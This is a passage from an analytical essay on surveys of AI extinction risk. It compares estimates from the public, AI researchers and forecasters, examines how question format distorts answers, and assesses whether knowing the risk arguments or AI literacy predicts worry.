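Answers of 50% need special care because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea, and a survey then records this as a prediction. Suppose 75 people in 100 think the risk is 2%, and the other 25 have no view and say 50%. The mean is 14%, although nobody in the sample believes the risk is close to that. The median is still 2%, but it would be 50% if more than half the sample had no view and gave that answer.

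The answers from the audience at the Harvard book talk are hard to interpret. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. Kestin and Soares don't claim that the public is ten times as worried as AI researchers. The audience was self-selected, and the question added the assumption that AI companies would proceed unimpeded. Kestin and Soares also point out that people ticked ranges instead of writing a number, and that AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers' survey. Someone who doesn't know would also naturally choose a range centered on 50%. The audience had more reason than most people to have an opinion, so ignorance probably explains only part of the result, but the survey can't show how much.

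### From 2% to one in 30 million

Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, for the probability of several disasters by 2100. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute then surveyed the same group again using a different format. It first showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage.

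| | Percentage format | "1 in X" format with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, which lowers the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270. A government that took the first figure seriously would treat AI as one of its most urgent problems, but the second would justify very little action.

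The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the test doesn't show which change affected the answers. Percentages may raise answers because most people think in whole numbers, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1 in 100. The list of rare events may have lowered answers by suggesting that tiny numbers were expected. In a follow-up, the institute cut the rarest events from the list, and several people picked the lowest probability still on it. They seem to have used it to mean "as unlikely as it gets." The same habit could explain why 1% was the most common answer in the Rethink Priorities survey.

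Most respondents probably had only a vague sense that extinction from AI was very improbable, with no number in mind. The second median was 1 in 30 million, so at least half of them gave an estimate that low, but it's hard to believe that many people hold a view precise enough to make extinction a third as likely as a given newborn becoming president. The test reveals much less about the worried minority. Someone who is sure that the risk is 30% has no reason to change their answer because the form has changed, and medians would not show whether they did.

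It is unclear whether examples make people more accurate. In the interview, Karger tested the method by asking Rodriguez to estimate the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the right answer of about 1 in 50,000. That answer comes from records of fatal stings, but no such records exist for human extinction, so nobody can check whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth. Karger thinks most people have little feeling for probabilities of one in a million or even 1%, because almost nothing in daily life is that rare.

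The ratio between the two risks changed much less between formats than the estimates themselves. The median for AI was 40% as large as the median for all causes in the first format and 50% as large in the second. So these graduates appear to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, even though they had no stable idea of how large any of the dangers is. Asking about relative risk may therefore be a better way to compare the public with experts than asking about absolute probability.

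When the interview came out in September 2024, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" format on superforecasters or experts. Superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and would presumably change their answers less than the public. This is less certain for AI researchers, since knowing how to train a neural network doesn't give anyone practice in telling 1% from 0.001%. Until someone tests them, it's unfair to treat the public's 2% as an accident of the format and the researchers' 5% as a considered judgment.

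### When both groups get the same question

In the first half of that test, the graduates answered in percentages, as the tournament participants had, so their estimates can be compared. The graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 2%, close to the AI experts' 3% and about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The AI experts' figure was so uncertain that its one-point difference from the public's means little. Karger's first reaction was to wonder if the institute had learned anything from its experts that it couldn't have learned from "random people on the internet".

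These graduates were not representative of the public, and their 2% estimate is far below the 15% that Rethink Priorities found for the same deadline. Education could be one reason. Another could be that the graduates had to consider several kinds of disaster, which may have led them to keep each estimate small. Because two surveys of non-experts can differ this much, it is risky to draw conclusions from any one of them.

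*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a more recent survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. On this question the public looks less worried than the other two groups. Its median estimate was 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

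That 35% is hard to reconcile with the polls. If 53% of Americans believed that AI would probably destroy humanity, most of them should think it at least as likely that AI would kill 50 people. Perhaps they expect extinction after 2050, or perhaps the panel is less worried than the people YouGov polled. The simplest explanation is that people often say "somewhat likely" when they mean a probability well below 50%, or have no number in mind. People can also picture a disaster with 50 deaths and compare it with real accidents, whereas those who agree that AI will destroy humanity may be expressing a mood more than making a forecast.

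The event in this question is minor compared with extinction, and someone can think accidents are nearly certain and extinction almost impossible. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the institute published medians for the experts but no figure for the public. The experts' medians ranged from 2% to 10% by 2100, depending on how fast AI advances. We therefore can't tell from the panel whether the public would also give a lower estimate than the experts for such a catastrophe.

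The public expects AI to be less important and to advance more slowly than experts and superforecasters do. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI will be in 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, experts averaged 8.06, superforecasters 7.89 and the public 7.25. The experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates since then, while the public's had hardly changed. The public's median date for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Public respondents also expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to manage three-hour tasks with the same reliability. A model passed three hours in early May, before the survey closed.

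The public is still gloomier about what AI will do. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but only 42% of the public did. Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of both groups had also found experts much more positive. The difference is largest for everyday abilities. Among experts, 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. About two-thirds of both groups expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. Many people seem to expect AI to be less capable than experts do, but still to make life worse. This is close to the opposite of the argument for extinction risk, which is that AI becomes dangerous by becoming very capable.

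One of the most careful comparisons concerns AI systems with subjective experience, meaning systems that can perceive and feel from a point of view of their own. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues put the same questions about such systems to 582 AI researchers who had published at major conferences and to a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Among the public, 59% agreed that these systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

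The 13-point gap is statistically significant, but it doesn't measure a difference in p(doom), because the statement compares two types of AI without specifying how dangerous either is. A person could agree with it and think both types are almost harmless, or disagree because they think both are equally deadly. The standard argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on AI having feelings, so someone who knows it well might disagree with the statement and be very worried. The public's higher figure may partly reflect films in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on its makers.

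The two groups' forecasts were much closer. The public's median probability that AI will have subjective experience by 2034 was 30%, and the researchers' was 25%. For 2100, the medians were 60% for the public and 70% for the researchers. The team found no significant difference between the groups when it combined each person's answers into a single forecast. The clearest disagreement was about whether AI will ever have subjective experience. The public's median probability that it never will was 25%, compared with 10% among researchers. Both groups rated their confidence at just over 50% on a scale from 0% to 100%.

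Dreksler and colleagues also varied the format, giving some people a year and asking for a probability, and giving others a probability and asking for a year. This made no significant difference to the forecasts, whereas the format changed answers by a factor of 600,000 in the institute's test. The two experiments changed different things, but their results are consistent if formats matter most when people are trying to express "almost impossible". The calmest members of the public would then give the least trustworthy answers, because someone who says 1% could mean almost anything below it, while someone who says 30% probably means about 30%.

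The two groups made similar forecasts but disagreed about what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of researchers. The public can be more cautious without estimating a higher risk, because most people have little to lose if the technology arrives late, while AI researchers have built careers on it and are curious about it.

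A cruder comparison gives a similar result. YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Overall, 41% were very or somewhat concerned, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. That group must include salespeople and office managers as well as engineers, so it's a poor stand-in for AI researchers. But if familiarity with technology made people much calmer or much more afraid about extinction, one might have expected a larger difference.

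When the public and AI researchers are asked the same question, there is little evidence that the public thinks extinction from AI is much more likely than researchers do. They differ mostly on whether AI will benefit people and how cautious its developers should be. But the only direct comparison of extinction estimates comes from the tournament, which compared graduates with a small group of AI experts and is now several years old. A median can also hide a change among the most worried people. If the 17% who told Public First that AI destroying humanity was "almost certain" meant it literally, they are far more alarmed than the typical researcher.

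## Are AI researchers who know the risk arguments more worried?

AI researchers who know the risk arguments are probably slightly more worried, but the evidence is thin. In a survey published in January 2025, Field found that AI researchers and engineers who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risk overstated. About seven safety researchers may account for most of that result. In AI Impacts' much larger survey, people who had thought more about the subject gave a higher estimate on one question about catastrophe and the same estimate on another.

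### What Field asked

Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and participants in ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge, England. The fellowship supported Field's work, and its participants made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

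Respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The four from machine learning were machine learning algorithms, logistic regression, empirical risk minimization and Markov random fields. These are the four from AI safety, with the share who knew each one well or fairly well:

- the AI alignment problem (47%)
- scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors (23%)
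- instrumental convergence (21%)
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to build AI that pursues what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed (8%)

Field's abstract wrongly describes the 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. Another 16% knew the concept a little, which brings the total to 37%. The true share who had heard of it is higher, because the remaining 63% includes people who knew only the name.

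For the other half of the comparison, Field needed statements on which worried and calm experts would disagree. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with AI experts, then turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, slightly shortened | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
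|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, whose welfare matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
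| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

None of the nine items had respondents estimate a probability. The closest measure of alarm is the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and it's a loose one because the answer depends on whose claims a person has in mind. Field mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%. Someone who puts it at 20% could agree that such claims are overstated and still be very worried about AI. The shares of respondents who agreed that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned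 about them add up to 120%, so at least 20% agreed with both.

### How strong is the link?

People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field reports that 15% of people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that we can always turn AI off, against 41% of everyone else. Similarly, 29% of those familiar with instrumental convergence thought future AIs would be tools without their own goals, against 41% of the rest. The most worried people knew slightly less about machine learning than the others.

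From this, Field concludes that skepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. The paper also overstates the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern by calling it strong. The correlation is −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. With roughly 83 people answering, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.42 to −0.02, so the true correlation could be moderate or practically zero.

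Some of the correlations could also be due to chance. Four safety concepts and nine statements make 36 pairs, and if familiarity had nothing to do with any of the beliefs, about two of the 36 correlations would still pass the usual test of statistical significance. The significant correlations that Field reports for some of the key beliefs point in the expected direction, so chance probably isn't the full explanation. But testing so many pairs makes any single correlation weaker evidence.

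Measurement error works in the opposite direction, because it usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. A single self-rating of knowledge and a single agree-or-disagree item about belief are both noisy measures. If Field had been able to properly test people on the risk arguments, the link might have been stronger, or it might have disappeared if the self-ratings mostly reflect interest in the subject.

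Field sees two worldviews behind the answers. In one, AI is a controllable tool: it will have no goals of its own, people can switch it off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives toward self-preservation, and researchers ought to be concerned. People who leaned toward the tool view knew less safety vocabulary and wanted AGI sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Those who wanted AGI soon, though not as fast as possible, averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 1.8 for those who wanted it never to be built.

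These are clusters of opinions, though, and the experts themselves may not fall into two camps. Field drew a line between two beliefs when they correlated at 0.25 or more, so many experts could still hold some opinions from each cluster. The correlation of −0.23 between familiarity and worry would have been slightly too weak for a line.

### Seven people

Field's breakdown by occupation is consistent with 86 people: 57 academics, 14 in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. Only seven of the eight safety researchers appear to have rated the nine statements, since their averages are all multiples of one seventh. For example, their average for "overstated" is 1.57, or 11 divided by 7.

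These seven differ so much from everyone else that they could produce the correlation nearly by themselves. The averages imply that 83 people rated the statements. On the "overstated" item the seven averaged 1.57 and the other 76 averaged about 3.28, with a standard deviation of 1.19 for the whole sample. That is enough to work out how strongly merely *being* a safety researcher correlates with the answer. If *p* is the share of safety researchers, here 7/83, then

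r = (1.57 − 3.28) / 1.19 × √(p(1 − p)) ≈ −0.40

Belonging to this group therefore predicts the answer better than knowing about instrumental convergence does, accounting for about 16% of the variation compared with 5%.

Field doesn't report how much of the −0.23 correlation remains without the seven safety researchers, but a rough estimate is possible. About 17 of the 83 would have known instrumental convergence well or fairly well. If all seven safety researchers were among them, which seems likely, then being a safety researcher correlates with knowing the term at about 0.6. If knowing the term made no difference to anybody's opinion, and safety researchers just happened both to know it and to be worried, the correlation between knowing the term and calling the risk overstated would be 0.6 × −0.40, or −0.24, which is almost exactly what Field found.

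The estimate treats knowledge as all or nothing, whereas Field used the full five-point scale, so the match is partly luck. Still, the survey is compatible with no link among the academics and engineers, who are most of the sample and the people Field's conclusion is about. Rerunning the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether there is one.

The comparison of 15% with 41% has the same weakness. The percentages fit 3 people out of 20 and 26 out of 63. The seven safety researchers' average of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed that we can always turn AI off. If all seven were among the 20 who knew scalable oversight, 3 of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. That is still lower than 41%, but with only 13 people, chance would often produce a gap of that size. Chance could also easily produce the gap between 29% and 41% on whether AIs will be tools, even with the safety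 researchers included.

Safety researchers know the arguments best, so removing them takes most of the knowledge out of the sample. With them included, it's true that people who know the safety literature are more worried. But that doesn't show that calm researchers would worry if they knew more, because most of the seven came through one fellowship. Similarly, if most of the people who knew any theology in a survey of religious belief came from one seminary, the survey would find that knowledge goes with faith, but it wouldn't show that atheists would believe if they read more.

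The answers to the individual statements also cast doubt on the idea that learning about instrumental convergence makes people worry. If it did, safety researchers should stand out on whether self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, since that is roughly what the concept predicts. But they averaged 3.71 on that statement, only slightly above the academics' 3.35. The gaps are far larger on whether we can always turn AI off, whether AGI is too far away to worry about, and whether existing methods can produce it. Some safety researchers may have balked at the word "spontaneously" in the full statement, since the argument is that such drives follow from having goals. Or the two groups may differ mainly over how soon powerful AI will arrive and whether anyone could stop it. Views on timing have little to do with the arguments Field tested people on, since an engineer could know those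 arguments well and still be calm because AGI seemed a century away.

### Larger surveys

In AI Impacts' larger 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9% on questions about extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about the subject.

On the question about five long-run outcomes, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found that the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% both among people who had thought more about advanced AI and among those who had thought less. People who had thought more were, if anything, more hopeful, with a median of 15% for an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among those who had thought less. Thinking about advanced AI may make people take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes more seriously.

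One of the paper's tables shows a far larger difference, but it conflicts with the survey's overall result. In the table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject and 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Together that is about 1,000 people. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030, gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% *or more*, which leaves about 30 among the 970 or so who had thought about the subject a moderate amount. It isn't believable that only 3% of this middle group were this pessimistic when the other two groups were at 34% and 71%, so the 71% is almost certainly a mistake.

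The AI Impacts scale also measured how much researchers had thought about the topic, not how much they knew about it. It defined "a lot" as having "thought enough to have my own views on the topic", which describes a confident skeptic as well as a worried researcher. The anonymized answers are public, and AI Impacts published a reanalysis with open-source code in December 2024, so anyone can calculate a proper correlation between thought and worry.

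The survey is more informative about technical expertise. Worry should fade with experience if it comes from not understanding the technology, and it does fade a little. Of all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 51% of those with ten or more years in their field and 48% of those with 20 or more. The pattern is weaker for citations: the share was 62% among researchers with at least 100 citations and 56% among those with at least 10,000. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority has little effect, which fits Field's finding that the most worried respondents knew only slightly less machine learning. Experienced researchers could also be calmer for reasons unrelated to knowledge. People who entered AI 20 years ago have seen several rounds of excitement come to nothing, which may have made them rightly sceptical or slow to notice a real change.

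The University College London survey offers little evidence on this question. Its open question about people's greatest worry could in principle have shown whether those who mention extinction know more about the arguments, but Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, compares researchers by workplace instead. About 3% of those in academia named existential risk, and about 3% of those in industry did.

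### What could explain the link?

Each side tends to attribute the other's view to ignorance. Field suspects that researchers who aren't worried haven't read the safety literature. When AI Impacts asked 671 AI researchers whether people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Karanam reports that more researchers named the public's misunderstanding of AI as their greatest worry (5.4%) than named existential risk. Both sides could be right about some people, but ignorance is only one of several possible causes of any link between knowledge and worry among experts.

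The simplest explanation is that knowledge causes worry. An engineer who assumes that a misbehaving AI can always be switched off might become more worried after learning about instrumental convergence, having lost a reason to be calm. This must happen to some people, but it's unclear how many.

Researchers could also learn about the risk arguments because they are already worried. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone has more reason to read about alignment than someone who puts the chance at 0.1%. A skeptic may have considered the argument years ago, found a flaw in it and never learned what "scalable oversight" means. That person would count as unfamiliar in Field's survey, but more reading wouldn't necessarily change their mind.

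Institutions may also link knowledge of the risk arguments to worry. A safety fellowship attracts applicants who already take the risk seriously, and probably favors the keenest of them. Those who get in spend months among people who share a vocabulary and an outlook, and are likely to pick up more of both. Field's results are weak evidence of this. The seven safety researchers averaged 4.29 on whether some AIs may be moral patients, a full point above academics and engineers. Knowing about scalable oversight is no reason to care about AI welfare, but people who move in the same circles tend to agree on many things, including logically unrelated ones. Seven people are too few to make much of this, however, and another explanation is that anyone who thinks hard about future AI will end up considering both subjects. People also tend to learn the term "coherent extrapolated volition" by spending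 time in a particular community, so familiarity with the term may partly measure membership in it.

Temperament could also produce the link. Field cites the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who distinguishes an engineering approach, which starts from the problems of existing systems, from a philosophical one, which uses thought experiments to reason about very advanced systems. People who like thought experiments are more likely to read the literature on AI risk, which is full of them, and to find it convincing. Knowledge and worry would then go together without either causing the other.

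Many calm researchers may not have a considered position on the risk. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the field's inaction comes less from confident beliefs about AI than from an implicit sense that things go well by default, and that nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence otherwise. This is an outside observer's impression and isn't based on a survey. If it's right, teaching researchers the arguments might do little, because the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Two people can know the same argument and agree that it is plausible but unproven, yet disagree about whether that is a reason to worry.

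A correlation can't separate these explanations, but an experiment can test the first, and Field included a small one. After rating the nine statements, each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which summarizes the worry about alignment
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that is mostly about other technologies
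- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison

Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing of the four. Field takes the result as a sign that experts hold firm worldviews and may be defensive about them.

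It may just as well reflect the experiment's small size. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If people's answers before and after reading correlate at 0.8, an experiment this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a text's effect only if the text moved its readers about 0.6 points more than the WIRED article did. Academics and safety researchers differ by 1.7 points on whether the risks are overstated, so the experiment could easily have missed a text that closed a quarter of that gap. Field can more or less rule out that a few minutes' reading gives a typical academic the opinions of a safety researcher, but few people would have expected that anyway.

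The test of the argument itself was even smaller, because only Russell's readers got a summary of the case about alignment, and they spent less than five minutes reading it. Kestin and Soares studied a much longer exposure, an evening with a committed advocate, by asking people questions before and after.

Some of the comments that respondents left after reading suggest that skepticism doesn't come only from a lack of information. One respondent complained that the text extrapolated naively from a set of data points, and said that by the same logic Moore's law would eventually give us transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics. This reader may be wrong about AI, but had clearly followed the argument and found a step to reject. Another dismissed a text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, has heard the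 case for catastrophe many times and puts the probability below 1%, while Yampolskiy, who knows the same arguments, puts it at 99%.

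## Are members of the public who know more about AI more worried?

It depends on what they know. Americans who do better on a test of how AI works are slightly less afraid of it. Frequent users expect AI to do less harm to the country than non-users expect, but when YouGov asked about human extinction in 2023, frequent users were more worried than non-users. Nobody appears to have tested a representative sample of the public on the arguments for extinction risk, which is the most relevant kind of knowledge here.

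### People who understand AI better

Some of the best evidence on AI literacy comes from marketing research. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, studied which consumers are keenest to use AI. In one of their seven studies, 1,000 people from an online panel answered 17 multiple-choice questions about AI and rated four fears from 1 to 7: that AI will make us lose our humanity, turn against humans, make humans obsolete, and make people lose the ability to connect with each other.

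Each extra correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear, so someone with 15 correct answers would be, on average, about half a point less afraid than someone with 10. The correlation of about −0.11 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but test scores account for only about 1% of the variation in fear.

General education, rather than knowledge of AI, may explain why high scorers are slightly calmer. In another of the studies, scores on the same test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. Only one of the four fears, that AI will turn against humans, comes close to the extinction argument.

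High scorers also thought AI was more capable than low scorers did, but were less afraid of it. In the argument for extinction risk, AI's capability makes it dangerous, so high scorers either hadn't heard the argument or weren't persuaded by it. Low scorers were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it. They were also more eager to use it, despite being more afraid, so a person's enthusiasm for AI products is a poor guide to how worried they are.

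How much schooling people have makes no visible difference to how risky they think AI is. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. Among both college graduates and people with a high school education or less, about 48% thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. The graduates were more likely to expect large benefits (28% versus 21%) and much more likely to support industry funding for AI research (61% versus 39%).

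Studies that rely on self-rated knowledge deserve less weight, since self-ratings barely correlate with test scores. Self-ratings can also create a false link between knowledge and worry. In *A double-edged impact of AI literacy on consumers’ willingness*, people rated their literacy by how much they agreed with statements such as "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence", and rated the risks of AI on the same seven-point scale of agreement. Someone who tends to agree with any statement will score high on both, and enough such people would make the two scores correlate.

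### People who use AI more

Frequent users of AI don't necessarily understand it better. Among the 401 people who took both the AI test and the general-knowledge quiz in Tully and colleagues' study, those who had used AI tools more in the previous six months tended to score lower on the AI test, with a correlation of about −0.28.

For the effect of use on worry, the best recent data are in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July. The center splits its results by how often people had used AI in the past month:

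| | Never | Once to a few times | Many times or almost every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 53% | 76% | 91% |
| Expect a negative impact on the US over 10 years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect a negative impact on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect a negative impact on privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

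Heavy users are much less gloomy about AI's overall impact, but just as gloomy as everyone else about jobs and privacy, most likely because they see more benefits to weigh against the harms. Among heavy users, 44% expected AI to be good for education, compared with 14% of non-users. College graduates in the survey by Eom and colleagues also expected more good from AI without expecting less harm.

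Age doesn't explain why users are more optimistic about AI than non-users. People over 65 were the most likely not to use AI, but they were less negative about it than adults under 30, so if anything, age makes the link between use and optimism look weaker than it is. It's harder to rule out that people avoid AI because they dislike it. The center interviewed 1,241 people in both February and March, so it could check whether those who started using AI in between became more positive.

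None of the center's questions was about extinction, and the only figures on that subject show the opposite pattern. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. ChatGPT was new then, and its early users probably also followed news about AI, including the warnings. Some of the gap may have had little to do with AI. Never-users were also less concerned about some other threats, and one in ten Americans was concerned about all nine possible causes of extinction on YouGov's list, including an alien invasion.

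Both results could be true today, since a person who finds AI impressive might expect it to be useful for ten years and deadly after that. But the older result may no longer hold, because four in five Americans have used AI in the past month, so frequent users are no longer the unusual group they were in 2023.

### Awareness of extinction risk

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, has come closest to tracking whether the public knows about AI extinction risk. Since December 2022 it has asked samples of 300 Americans on the survey platform Prolific to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Anyone who lists AI, robots or computers counts as "aware". The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the Observatory's 2026 update, *34% of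 the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

The title is too strong for a sample of 300 people on one website. Awareness among Prolific users has probably grown, but the 95% confidence interval for the rise from 24% to 34% is roughly 3 to 17 percentage points, so it is unclear how fast. According to the update, the increase may be speeding up, but this is somewhat speculative and the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself.

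A bigger problem is that the question doesn't measure awareness. Thorstad, who knows the arguments well, would count as unaware if he listed nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid, while someone who has only seen *The Terminator* could count as aware. People list AI when they think it's among the most likely causes of extinction, so listing it is already a sign of worry. Using that answer to show that aware people worry more would be circular.

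Because people could name only three causes, the result also depends on their other fears. The Existential Risk Observatory replies that few people have three other serious extinction worries, since most find extinction almost absurd. But when Rethink Priorities put nearly the same question to 1,452 British adults in 2024, about 90% named three different causes, though they may not have taken all of them seriously. Voters for Reform, a right-wing party, were the most likely to name AI. Rethink Priorities thinks this may be only because they were much less likely to name climate change, which left room for another answer.

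That survey, which was weighted more carefully than the American ones, estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI. More educated people were no more likely to name it. When YouGov gave the British public a list of threats to choose from in 2023, about 17% picked AI. To explain the difference, Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but feel it is too silly to write down. If the second explanation is right, some of the American increase could have happened without anyone learning anything, because famous scientists have made it more respectable to say that AI might kill everyone.

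General worry about AI didn't rise with the increase either. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, the same share as in the summer of 2023, while the observatory's figure nearly tripled over roughly the same period. This doesn't prove that hearing about extinction has no effect on people, because someone whose worry shifted from losing their job in 2023 to dying in 2026 would have given Pew the same answer both times.

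### Dread and unfamiliarity

Two older theories of risk perception may help explain why knowing more about AI has so little effect. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, such as bicycles and nuclear power, on qualities like how new or controllable they seemed. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences between hazards. Dread is highest for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and unfamiliarity is highest for those that seem new, invisible and poorly understood.

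Ordinary people judged risk mostly by how much dread a hazard evoked, while experts relied more on how many people it kills each year. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, but experts ranked it 20th.

Slovic's theory predicts that many people will find the idea of an AI wiping out humanity alarming whether or not they know the arguments, because such an AI would score near the maximum on dread and high on unfamiliarity. The theory also suggests that people should become less alarmed as AI becomes familiar. The low scorers studied by Tully and colleagues, who found AI both magical and frightening, fit this prediction, and so do the non-users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey. Pew's trend doesn't, because Americans have had three years to get used to chatbots and are no less concerned.

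Slovic was explaining why people fear some hazards more than others, not differences between people, so these are only loose tests of his theory. But it does suggest that different kinds of knowledge could have opposite effects. Learning that a chatbot works by predicting words makes AI less mysterious, which should reduce worry. Learning why a capable agent might resist being switched off makes AI seem less controllable, which should increase it. Field found a faint version of this pattern among AI experts, though a handful of safety researchers may account for it. If the same is true of the public, testing general AI literacy will be little help in predicting what would happen if more people learned the risk arguments.

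### Knowledge and group identity

The other theory comes from research on climate change. *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2012) used a sample of 1,540 Americans to test many scientists' assumption that people who weren't worried about the climate didn't know enough science. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind the study, those with the most scientific knowledge and the best technical reasoning were the most divided along cultural lines, rather than the most concerned.

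Dan Kahan argues that people gain very little from being right about the climate, since one person's opinion has no effect on it, but they can lose friends by disagreeing with their own group. People who are good at reasoning are good at finding reasons to believe what their group believes. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that knowledge will make little difference to worry overall, and that the political divide will be widest among people who know the most.

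This happens only when a risk has become a political symbol, and many risks never become one. *Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge—and Ignorance* illustrates this with a 2014 survey of 1,800 Americans, in which political outlook divided people on some risks but not others. In October 2025, AI still didn't seem to divide people politically. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought it very or extremely risky for society. Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychological research, also found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI. Its full model explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people.

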